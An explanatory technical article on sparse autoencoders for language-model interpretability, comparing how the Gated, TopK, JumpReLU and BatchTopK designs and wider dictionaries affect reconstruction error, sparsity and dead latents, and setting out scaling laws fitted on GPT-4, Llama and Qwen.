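# Architecture versus width in sparse autoencoders: what improves their quality

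## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what makes one better than another?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a combination of simpler parts. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. These numbers determine what the model writes next, but many of them mean little to a person on their own. An SAE expresses the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. SAEs became a central tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, after two groups applied them to language models in the autumn of 2023.

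Researchers can improve an SAE by changing its design, or by using more computing power to train a wider dictionary on more data.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Single neurons, each of which supplies one number of the vector, can be poor units to study because one neuron may respond to unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one neuron in a one-layer language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

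The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and showed that superposition occurs when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The drawback is that features that share dimensions can interfere with one another.

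*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, gives the smallest possible case, in which a single number stores two yes-or-no features. The first feature adds 1 when it is present, and the second subtracts 1. A positive value signals the first feature and a negative value the second. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in ten thousand. Similarly, three features fit into two dimensions along directions 120 degrees apart. A neuron that measures one axis of that plane always responds to more than one feature.

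Neurons can also respond to several features for reasons other than superposition. Two features can lie at right angles to each other, and so not interfere, but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature, and about 0.7 if it fires identically for two. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron, and no SAE could separate the two features from that neuron's output, which is the same for both.

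Where features have their own directions, we can look for them with sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) describes this task as finding a set of directions such that a combination of only a few of them rebuilds each activation. Without the limit to a few directions, the problem would have no unique answer, because there are more directions than numbers in the activation vector.

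### The original design

Write x for the activation vector, which holds d numbers, and n for the width of the SAE, the number of entries in its dictionary. The original SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

E is an n × d matrix, and D is a d × n matrix. The encoder first subtracts b, a vector of d numbers, and the decoder adds it back at the end. The vector c holds n offsets, one per dictionary entry. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result z is a list of n strengths, most of them zero after training, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Each of the n learned units is called a latent. Row i of E determines when latent i becomes active, and column i of D is the direction it contributes. Many researchers prefer "latent" to "feature" because a unit may not match anything the language model represents.

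Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise a loss with two terms:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths in z multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active. The columns of D have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without activating fewer latents, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to keep the reconstruction the same.

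Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but a count gives no useful gradient for training, so they use the L1 penalty instead. This penalty increases with the strength of the active latents as well as their number. For a single latent whose correct strength is s, minimising (s − z)² + λz gives z = s − λ/2, so the latent is too weak whenever it is active. Much of the later work on design has aimed to remove this bias.

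### How researchers measure quality

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The mean squared error (MSE) between x and x̂ measures the quality of the reconstruction. Raw MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained, for which *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula

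E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here E is the average over tokens, and x̄ is the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus this fraction. A single direction with very large values can dominate this measure, so the same paper also computes it without the direction of greatest variance.

Both measures treat all errors of the same size alike, whether or not they affect what the language model does. Loss recovered tests the effect directly. The researcher runs the language model with x̂ in place of x and records its cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Then

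loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_model)

where H_model is the loss of the untouched model, H_SAE the loss with the reconstruction and H_zero the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before.

High scores on this scale are easy to get because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that almost any SAE looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with that SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a language model trained with 10% of its compute. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zeros, so their scores can't be compared with scores that use zeros.

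An SAE's width can overstate the number of latents it uses, because some latents stop activating. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead when it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died. An SAE with 90% of its latents dead still takes the compute of its full width to train, but only a tenth of its latents are usable.

### Why comparisons need equal L0

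An SAE can usually reduce its error by using more latents, so its error means little unless we also know its sparsity. Suppose an activation is the sum of four perpendicular parts with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its squared length is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30. SAE A has learned the four directions exactly. SAE B's directions are slightly off, so each captures only 90% of its part's squared length. Both SAEs use their strongest latents first.

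| Active latents | Squared error, SAE A | Squared error, SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 (47%) | 15.6 (52%) |
| 2 | 5.0 (17%) | 7.5 (25%) |
| 3 | 1.0 (3%) | 3.9 (13%) |
| 4 | 0.0 (0%) | 3.0 (10%) |

Every direction in B's dictionary is worse than A's, and with three active latents each, A has an error of 3% and B has an error of 13%. But if A used only two active latents, its error would be 17%, and B would look better.

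For this reason, researchers train the same design several times at different sparsities and plot the error against L0. The curve of the lowest error reached at each L0 is the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, and one design is better than another wherever its curve is lower. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues recommend in *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, that the runs cover at least the range from 20 to 200 active latents. With an L1 penalty, researchers can control L0 only indirectly, by choosing λ, so Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between runs to compare designs at the same L0. *Aligned Training* (2026), which introduces a new training method, also compares explained variance and recovered loss at matched L0.

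### What each lever costs

The matrices E and D hold n × d numbers each, so an SAE has about 2dn parameters; the offsets add very few. Running it on one token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 4dn operations. Computing the gradients takes roughly twice as many, 8dn, so training takes about 12dn operations per token.

Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion parameters, has activation vectors of size d = 2,304. An SAE with n = 65,536 latents for this model has about 302 million parameters and needs 1.8 billion operations per token, or about 9 × 10¹⁷ over 500 million tokens. An SAE with 4,096 latents would need about 6 × 10¹⁶ on the same data. Neither total includes running the language model to produce the activations. That computation depends on the number of tokens, not on the SAE's width.

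In this formula, doubling either the width or the amount of data therefore doubles the training compute. Wider SAEs also need more memory, and more compute to run after training. SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions to billions of tokens, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh and Mathai, 2026). Producing Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs, took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, according to figures that Shi and colleagues collected.

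The formula counts every multiplication, including those by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips most of the zeros. Only the encoder's first pass, which takes 2·n·d of the 12·n·d operations, still uses the whole matrix, so they put the greatest possible saving at a factor of six.

A new design usually doesn't change n or d, so it adds little compute to a training run. For example, the extra training term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents adds about 10%. Most of the effort goes into finding and tuning the design. For their baseline with the L1 penalty, they tried five values of λ and four learning rates. A design that lets researchers fix L0 in advance avoids part of that search.

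### Why the frontier is only a proxy

People train SAEs to understand the language model, and the frontier can improve without any gain in understanding. Imagine an SAE of unlimited width with exactly one active latent per token. Its dictionary contains a direction for every activation that could occur, so it can reconstruct each one perfectly by scaling the matching direction. This is the best possible SAE on the frontier, but it explains nothing because each latent is only a label for one whole activation, and two related sentences need not have any latent in common. Both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues make this point against relying on the frontier alone. Principal component analysis, a classical statistical method, is equally uninformative at the other extreme. It reconstructs every activation perfectly with d directions, but nearly all of them are active all the time.

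A mild form of the problem occurs at ordinary widths. Choosing one latent out of 4,096 conveys 12 bits of information, and choosing one out of 65,536 conveys 16. A wider SAE can therefore encode more information about the activation with the same number of active latents, and some of its lower error comes from this alone. Gao and colleagues conclude that comparing MSE across widths is not fair. A better design at the same width and L0 doesn't have this advantage, though it may still lower the error without improving interpretability.

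The frontier is still the standard measure of SAE quality, largely because there is no better one. Bricken and colleagues wanted a single number to guide their work and first tried the total information needed to describe the SAE and the data. This measure did not track how interpretable the latents seemed, and SAEs with hundreds of active latents sometimes scored better on it than sparser ones. They ended up combining several signals, including reading through the latents by hand. Karvonen and colleagues regard a good frontier as necessary but not sufficient.

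For their benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and on Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. They covered seven designs (the ReLU baseline, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, P-Annealing and Matryoshka), widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so training the widest took sixteen times as much compute as training the narrowest.

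The suite holds the data fixed, so we can compare the effect of a design change with that of a known increase in compute, and ask whether new ideas or more compute have done more to improve SAEs.

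## How do Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders work?

Between April and December 2024, researchers published the Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAE designs. All four keep the original decoder and change how the encoder selects latents. A latent becomes active only if it passes a test, and passing does not weaken it, whereas the original encoder can't screen out some latents without also weakening the ones it keeps.

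### Two faults in the original encoder

Researchers call the weakening of active latents by the L1 penalty shrinkage. To measure it in a trained SAE, we can look for the number γ by which we should divide every reconstruction to bring it as close as possible to the original activation. The answer is

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂ · x]

An SAE without shrinkage has γ = 1. If γ is 0.8, the reconstructions are too short, and lengthening them by 25% would minimize the error.

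The ReLU causes a separate problem. The encoder measures how far an activation points along a latent's direction, and because features overlap in superposition, this measurement is rarely zero even when the feature is absent. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature that is present on half of all inputs. The measurement averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when the feature is present, and noise from other features gives it an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent.

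A plain ReLU would make this latent active on half of the inputs that lack the feature. An offset of −1 cuts that share to 16% and misses only 2% of the inputs that have it, but it also subtracts 1 from every measurement of the feature, so a 2 becomes a 1. Doubling the encoder's scale would restore the 2 but turn a 3 into a 4 and a 1.5 into a 1. A threshold at 1 zeroes the latent on the same inputs as the offset and leaves every measurement above 1 unchanged.

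Both faults arise because the same number represents whether a feature is present and how strong it is. Sparsity requires limiting how many latents are active, but not how strongly they activate.

### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their colleagues at Google DeepMind split the encoder into two paths. In the notation of the original design:

Gate: g = E(x − b) + c

Strength: m = r ⊙ E(x − b) + c′

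Output: zᵢ = ReLU(mᵢ) if gᵢ > 0, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, r holds one positive scale per latent, and c′ is a second set of offsets. Both paths use the same matrix E, so the design adds only 2n parameters to the original roughly 2dn. A separate matrix for each path would increase the parameter count by about 50%, and it performed slightly worse in a test on a one-layer language model.

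Because its two paths share a matrix, the encoder of a trained Gated SAE works like an ordinary encoder with a separate threshold for each latent. Substituting g into the formula for m gives m = r ⊙ g + (c′ − r ⊙ c), so the gate of latent i opens exactly when mᵢ exceeds θᵢ = c′ᵢ − rᵢcᵢ.

The gate is difficult to train because it is a step: a small change in g usually changes nothing, so it provides no gradient. The researchers therefore apply the L1 penalty to the positive part of g and add a third term to the loss:

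Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is the reconstruction that the decoder produces from ReLU(g) instead of z. The third term trains the gate to respond to features that help reconstruct the activation. Without it, training would only push the gate to close. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken values in g can't distort the dictionary. Letting it update the decoder as well reduced performance.

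The extra reconstruction increases training compute by up to 50%. The decoder accounts for half of the 12dn operations per token in the original design, so running it twice adds at most 6dn. Total training time usually increases by less, because much of it is spent producing the activations or loading them from disk.

A fair test should give the older design the same compute. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the final version of the paper, did this by making the ReLU baseline 50% wider. They trained both designs on Gemma-7B, including its residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. These are two of their SAEs from layer 20:

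| | Gated | ReLU baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 131,072 | 196,608 |
| Active latents per token (L0) | 12.3 | 27.8 |
| Loss recovered | 97.14% | 97.15% |
| γ | 0.997 | 0.879 |
| Share of latents alive | 97% | 88% |

The Gated SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the baseline for the same recovered loss, and its shrinkage almost disappeared. Dead latents do not explain the difference, since the baseline had about 174,000 live latents, compared with 128,000 for the Gated SAE. Neither SAE was very faithful, as each raised the language model's loss from 2.54 to 3.03.

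Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated SAEs needed about half the baseline's L0 at many of the places they tested in Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B. Some of the larger gaps are less informative. At layer 6 of Gemma-7B, a Gated SAE with 4.3 active latents matched a baseline with 25.4, but only 39% of that baseline's latents were alive. Training the baseline better would probably have narrowed the gap.

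Removing shrinkage accounts for only a small part of the Gated SAE's improvement over the ReLU SAE. To test this, the researchers took a trained ReLU SAE, froze its directions and learned only a new scale and offset for the strength of each latent. This corrected the shrinkage, but most of the gap between it and the Gated SAE remained. They concluded that gating also leads to better encoder and decoder directions.

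Another of their experiments suggests that gating improves the encoder more than the dictionary. They discarded the trained encoders and used a slower search algorithm to choose the latents and their strengths for each activation. With this algorithm, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary, so the ReLU SAE had a good dictionary but a weaker encoder.

Human raters found little difference in interpretability between latents from the different designs. They rated 342 latents from the two language models as interpretable (2 points), possibly interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0), without knowing which design each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

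### TopK SAEs

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty altogether. Their encoder, based on a 2013 idea by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, computes all n measurements, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

In a TopK autoencoder, L0 equals k, so the researcher sets it directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. TopK acts like a threshold that adjusts for each token so that exactly k latents pass.

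Since nothing in this loss favours weaker latents, TopK should not cause shrinkage. To check, Gao and colleagues recorded which latents were active on each activation, kept that selection and the decoder fixed, and searched for the strengths that minimised the error. In ReLU SAEs, the best strengths were higher on average than those the encoder had produced. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and were not consistently upward or downward. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs, which agrees with what Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their colleagues found for Gated SAEs.

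On GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents, TopK had lower error than the ReLU baseline at equal L0 and roughly the same error as Gated. With 131,072 latents, it also degraded the language model's predictions the least. The baselines generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

Part of TopK's advantage is available without retraining. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then applying TopK or a threshold sometimes works better than training it with a penalty strong enough to reach the same L0. This supports a caveat in the Gated paper that ReLU SAEs have many weakly active latents and that pruning them might close some of the gap.

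TopK has two drawbacks. Selecting the k largest of n values requires a partial sort, which is slow when n is large, although a faster approximate version gives similar results. The SAE also becomes specialized to the k used in training. Allowing a few more active latents after training reduces the error slightly, but allowing many more increases it a lot. Adding an eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k during training fixes this, but makes results at k slightly worse.

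The most important limitation of TopK is that it uses exactly k latents for every token, however simple or complicated the token's activation is. Gao and colleagues call this "likely suboptimal" and suggest limiting the average number of latents per token instead.

### Keeping latents alive

A latent that is never among the k largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and training can't make it useful again. ReLU latents can die in a similar way if their measurements are always negative. The problem tends to get worse as SAEs get wider. Anthropic researchers trained an SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

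An early remedy for dead latents was resampling, or periodically giving them new starting values. The original Gated SAEs relied on it. But resampling disturbs training, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and their colleagues found that it raised both L0 and the recovered loss, which made settings harder to compare.

One of two other remedies Gao and colleagues used was to start training with each encoder row parallel to the matching decoder column, so that a latent initially responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction. The two can then diverge during training. This starting point also substantially reduced the error.

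Their other remedy is AuxK, an extra term in the loss that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones have missed. It works as follows:

1. Compute the error that the SAE leaves, e = x − x̂.
2. Among the dead latents only, take those with the largest measurements, typically 512 of them.
3. Decode these latents to get ê, an attempt to rebuild the error.
4. Add ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32.

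A dead latent that happens to point towards something the SAE fails to reconstruct now receives a gradient, and its activation can grow until it is among the k largest.

The figure of up to 90% dead latents came from an SAE with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, trained without either remedy. With both remedies, 7% of latents were dead in the SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The SAEs differ in size and were trained on different language models, so comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of the remedies. Still, in the GPT-2 small runs with either remedy, the number of dead latents generally fell during training after an early spike.

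A separate test in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) supports the idea. Adding a term of the same form, also with a weight of 1/32, prevented much of the growth in dead latents.

Newer designs still need methods like AuxK. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version of it for units that have been inactive for 100 training steps on GPT-2, or 1,000 on the larger Mistral. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input.

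### JumpReLU SAEs

In July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent an explicit threshold and trained it directly. If u = E(x − b) + c is the list of measurements, then

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and zᵢ = 0 otherwise

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The last term is λ times the number of active latents, the count for which the L1 penalty was a proxy. Each active latent adds λ to the loss whether its activation is strong or weak, so the penalty does not push activations to shrink.

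When dictionary directions are perpendicular, the best threshold is √λ. Leaving out a latent whose correct strength is s adds s² to the error, while including it adds a penalty of λ, so the latent is worth including only if s² is greater than λ.

In a real SAE the directions overlap, and training has to find the thresholds. The obstacle is again a missing gradient. For any single activation, a small change in θᵢ almost never alters which latents are active, so the loss stays the same. But the average loss over many activations does change smoothly, because raising θᵢ slightly will exclude a few borderline cases. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

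(2θᵢ · E[dᵢ · (x − x̂) | uᵢ = θᵢ] − λ) · pᵢ(θᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the latent's dictionary direction, and the average covers only activations whose measurement lies exactly at the threshold. The part before −λ is the error that excluding these borderline cases would add, and λ is the penalty it would remove. The factor pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of measurements at the threshold, or how common borderline cases are. If λ is larger than the added error, the slope is negative and training raises the threshold.

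Hardly any measurements in a batch lie exactly at the threshold, so the researchers use all those within a narrow window around it. They do this with a straight-through estimator, which replaces the derivative of the step, which is zero almost everywhere, with a substitute that is non-zero inside the window. The estimates are noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide. The researchers scaled the activations to an average squared length of one and used a window width of 0.001. The shape of the window made little difference.

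The penalty affects only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder matrices learn only from the reconstruction error, as in a TopK SAE. Each training step needs only one reconstruction and no sorting, so training takes less compute than for a Gated or TopK SAE of the same width.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, at three places in each of three layers. They trained every SAE on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently damaged the language model's predictions less than Gated did. It was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. The researchers call JumpReLU a "mild improvement".

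A Gated SAE, like a JumpReLU SAE, amounts to one threshold per latent. The two designs can represent much the same encoders and differ mainly in their training loss. ProLU, an earlier design by Glen Taggart, combined a threshold with an L1 penalty, as Gated does, and Gao and colleagues found that it did worse than TopK. The results for Gated and ProLU suggest that having a threshold is not enough and that how it is trained matters too.

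JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without AuxK or resampling. Gated SAEs trained on the original loss had about 40% dead latents at layer 20, even with resampling. Gated SAEs trained with a modified penalty, which multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its dictionary direction, avoided this problem. But all the SAEs in this comparison started with matching encoder and decoder directions, so we can't attribute JumpReLU's low number of dead latents to its threshold alone.

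Like TopK, JumpReLU produces some latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents, but 80 of them would account for at least eight of the active latents on an average token. Gated SAEs had fewer such latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also checked whether the lower error made the latents less interpretable. Five people each rated one latent from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings, and the three designs received similar ratings. But with 135 ratings per design, the margin of error on a share near one half is about eight percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a small difference.

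In an automated study of 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, the language model Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of its activity, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activity on each token. The predictions matched the real activity slightly better on average for JumpReLU than for Gated, but scores varied far more among latents of the same design than between the two averages. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same text it had used to write the explanations, so the scores do not measure how well the explanations predict activity on new text. Neither study included the original ReLU design.

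### BatchTopK SAEs

JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary between tokens, but the researcher controls the average only indirectly, through λ. With TopK, the researcher sets the number directly, but it is the same for every token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda combined the two advantages in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2024) by sharing one budget across a batch. With B tokens in the batch, the encoder keeps the B × k largest strengths, wherever they occur. Their experiments used batches of 4,096 tokens, so k = 32 meant a budget of 131,072 active latents. The rest of the training method, including AuxK, is the same as for TopK.

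This rule would be awkward after training, because a token's active latents would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed threshold. For each of several batches, they find the smallest strength that the rule keeps, and they use the average of these values as the threshold. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with the same threshold for all latents. For perpendicular directions, one threshold would be enough, because √λ is the same for every latent. Separate thresholds could help where some latents pick up more noise than others.

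The number of active latents per token varied widely in practice, from one to more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, whose activations carry little information. A TopK SAE would have to use all k latents on each of these markers.

With L0 fixed at 32, BatchTopK had lower error than TopK on GPT-2 small at most of the widths tested, which ranged from 3,072 to 24,576 latents. It also did better than TopK on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, at every k tested (16, 32 and 64).

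BatchTopK had a lower error than JumpReLU on both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. It also did less damage to the language model's predictions on GPT-2 small, but on Gemma 2 2B this was true only at k = 16. JumpReLU may not have had its best settings in these tests, since Bussmann and colleagues trained on 1 billion tokens with a learning rate about four times as high as the one in *Jumping Ahead*.

Direct control of L0 is also less of an advantage over JumpReLU than it first appears. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already shown that JumpReLU can aim for a chosen L0 if the penalty becomes

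λ(‖z‖₀ / L0_target − 1)²

SAEs trained this way came close to the target L0 and had about the same error as ordinary JumpReLU SAEs. BatchTopK reaches a chosen L0 more simply, since it needs neither a penalty nor a substitute gradient. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret its latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK latents.

### The selection rules on two tokens

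To see how the rules differ, suppose the dictionary has four perpendicular directions of length one, all exactly right. The true strengths along them are (5, 4, 3, 0.5) for token A and (2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1) for token B. Each encoder may use four active latents in total across the two tokens.

| Encoder | Strengths for A | Strengths for B | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an offset of −1 | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3.25 + 1.53 = 4.78 |
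| TopK with k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.6, 0, 0 | 9.25 + 0.17 = 9.42 |
| JumpReLU or Gated with a threshold of 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 + 0.53 = 0.78 |
| BatchTopK with k = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 + 0.53 = 0.78 |

The ReLU encoder selects the right four latents but makes each one too weak by 1. An L1 penalty with λ = 2 would have the same effect, whereas an L0 penalty with λ = 1 would produce the threshold of 1. Multiplying all the ReLU strengths by 4/3, the best single factor, would reduce the error to 1.45. That is still nearly twice the threshold's error, because one factor can't correct both a 4 that should be 5 and a 1 that should be 2.

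TopK gets the strengths right but selects the wrong latents. It has to drop A's third feature, which has a strength of 3, and keep a feature of B with a strength of only 0.6. BatchTopK keeps A's third feature and drops the weak one from B. The smallest strength it keeps is 2, and any fixed threshold between 0.6 and 2 would select the same latents after training.

These numbers are chosen to show the mechanism, and they make TopK look worse than it is. If A were (5, 4, 0.5, 0.1) and B were (3, 2, 0.4, 0.1), both tokens would need exactly two latents. TopK would then leave an error of 0.43, the lowest possible with four active latents, and the ReLU encoder would leave 4.43. Real activations seem to lie between these cases. On GPT-2 small, TopK has a lower error than ReLU, so fixing the number of latents per token adds less error there than the faults of the original design do. BatchTopK's further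 improvement shows that fixing the number still adds some error.

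## How far does a wider dictionary reduce the error?

A wider dictionary usually lowers an SAE's error at a given L0, but each doubling of the width helps less than the one before. In fits to GPT-4, Llama and Gemma activations, the error appears to level off well above zero. Two possible reasons are that the activations contain noise and that a single continuously varying feature can take up many latents.

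### A scaling law for GPT-4

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from quantities such as its size. To find one for SAEs, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of different widths and sparsities on GPT-4, at a layer five sixths of the way through the network, until the error had almost stopped falling. They fitted this formula to the results:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k · log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

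Here L is the normalised error (the fraction of variance unexplained), n is the width, k is the number of active latents and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the SAE gets wider. The second term is the floor, or irreducible loss, which extra width cannot lower because it does not contain n. The formula applies only when k is small, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation.

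For k = 32 it simplifies to

L = 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.199

Widening the SAE from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million, a factor of 128, lowers the reducible part of the error from 0.22 to 0.10 and the total error from 0.42 to 0.30. Each doubling removes about 11% of the reducible part, so the first doubling lowers the total by 0.023 and the seventh by only 0.012. Halving the reducible part again would take about 1.2 billion latents and still leave a total error of 0.25.

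The formula gives these errors at other sparsities:

| Active latents (k) | 131,072 latents | 1.05 million latents | 16.8 million latents | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

Allowing more active latents reduces the error with much less extra compute than widening the dictionary. At 131,072 latents, doubling k from 32 to 64 has the same effect as making the SAE four times wider. Doubling k hardly changes the training compute, whereas quadrupling the width quadruples the compute per token. But with k = 64, a person has to read 64 latents per token instead of 32. Extra width also helps slightly more at higher k. At k = 64, each doubling of the width removes about 12% of the reducible error.

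The column for 16.8 million latents is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE of that width, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so they left it out of the series. They also warn that some of their individual fits on GPT-4 are noisy.

### Noise as a source of the floor

Gao and colleagues found that their formulas fitted the data much better when they included a floor on the error. They had not expected one at first, since an SAE with enough latents could have a separate direction for every activation. They suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the least structured may be little more than noise.

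For SAEs trained on noise (random vectors of 768 numbers, the size of GPT-2 small's activations), the error fell as n^(−0.04), where n is the SAE's width. For SAEs trained on real GPT-2 small activations, it fell as about n^(−0.26). Making the SAE 128 times wider therefore removes only 18% of the error on noise, compared with 72% on real activations.

Noise therefore doesn't produce a true floor, but the error it adds falls so slowly that a fitted formula would include most of it in the floor term. The experiment shows that noise could explain the floor for GPT-4, but not how much noise GPT-4's activations contain.

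### Fits to other language models

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, fitted a similar law to Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with k = 32 on activations from a middle layer. These are the best results for each width with 1.28 billion training tokens:

| Width | Variance unexplained | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
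| 16,000 | 34.7% | |
| 32,000 | 31.9% | 2.8 points |
| 64,000 | 29.7% | 2.2 points |
| 128,000 | 28.0% | 1.7 points |

The formula has separate terms for limited width and limited data. Each doubling of the width reduces the width term by about 29%, and the error has a floor of 24%. The error falls faster than under the GPT-4 law, but towards a higher floor.

The two laws predict very different gains from widening an SAE from about 130,000 latents to 16.8 million. The error would fall by 0.12 according to the GPT-4 law, but by less than 0.03 according to the Llama law. The Llama prediction is less secure because the widest SAE in that study was only eight times as wide as the narrowest. Over such a short range, a steep curve that levels off at a high error can look much like a shallow curve that levels off at a low one.

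Koriagin and colleagues checked their law by fitting it to the three narrower widths and predicting the error at 128,000 latents. The prediction was accurate for the largest token budget but less so for smaller ones, where the widest SAE had not finished learning. The check supports extrapolating by one doubling, but 16.8 million latents is seven doublings above 128,000. They also trained only one SAE per setting, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

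### Larger language models need wider SAEs

Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs with k = 32 on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture. Larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, so an SAE of fixed width has a higher error as the language model grows. Error also fell more slowly with SAE width on larger models.

Results from the Qwen3 models, an open family from Alibaba, are similar. Koriagin and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 32,000 latents on a layer near the middle of each model. The SAE explained 79.6% of the variance in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter one. They tested these models at only one width, so their results don't show whether the error also falls more slowly in larger models as width increases.

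Part of the difference may arise because larger models usually have activation vectors with more dimensions, so the same k is a smaller fraction of the total. Raising k with model size might keep the error down, but people would have more latents to read for each token.

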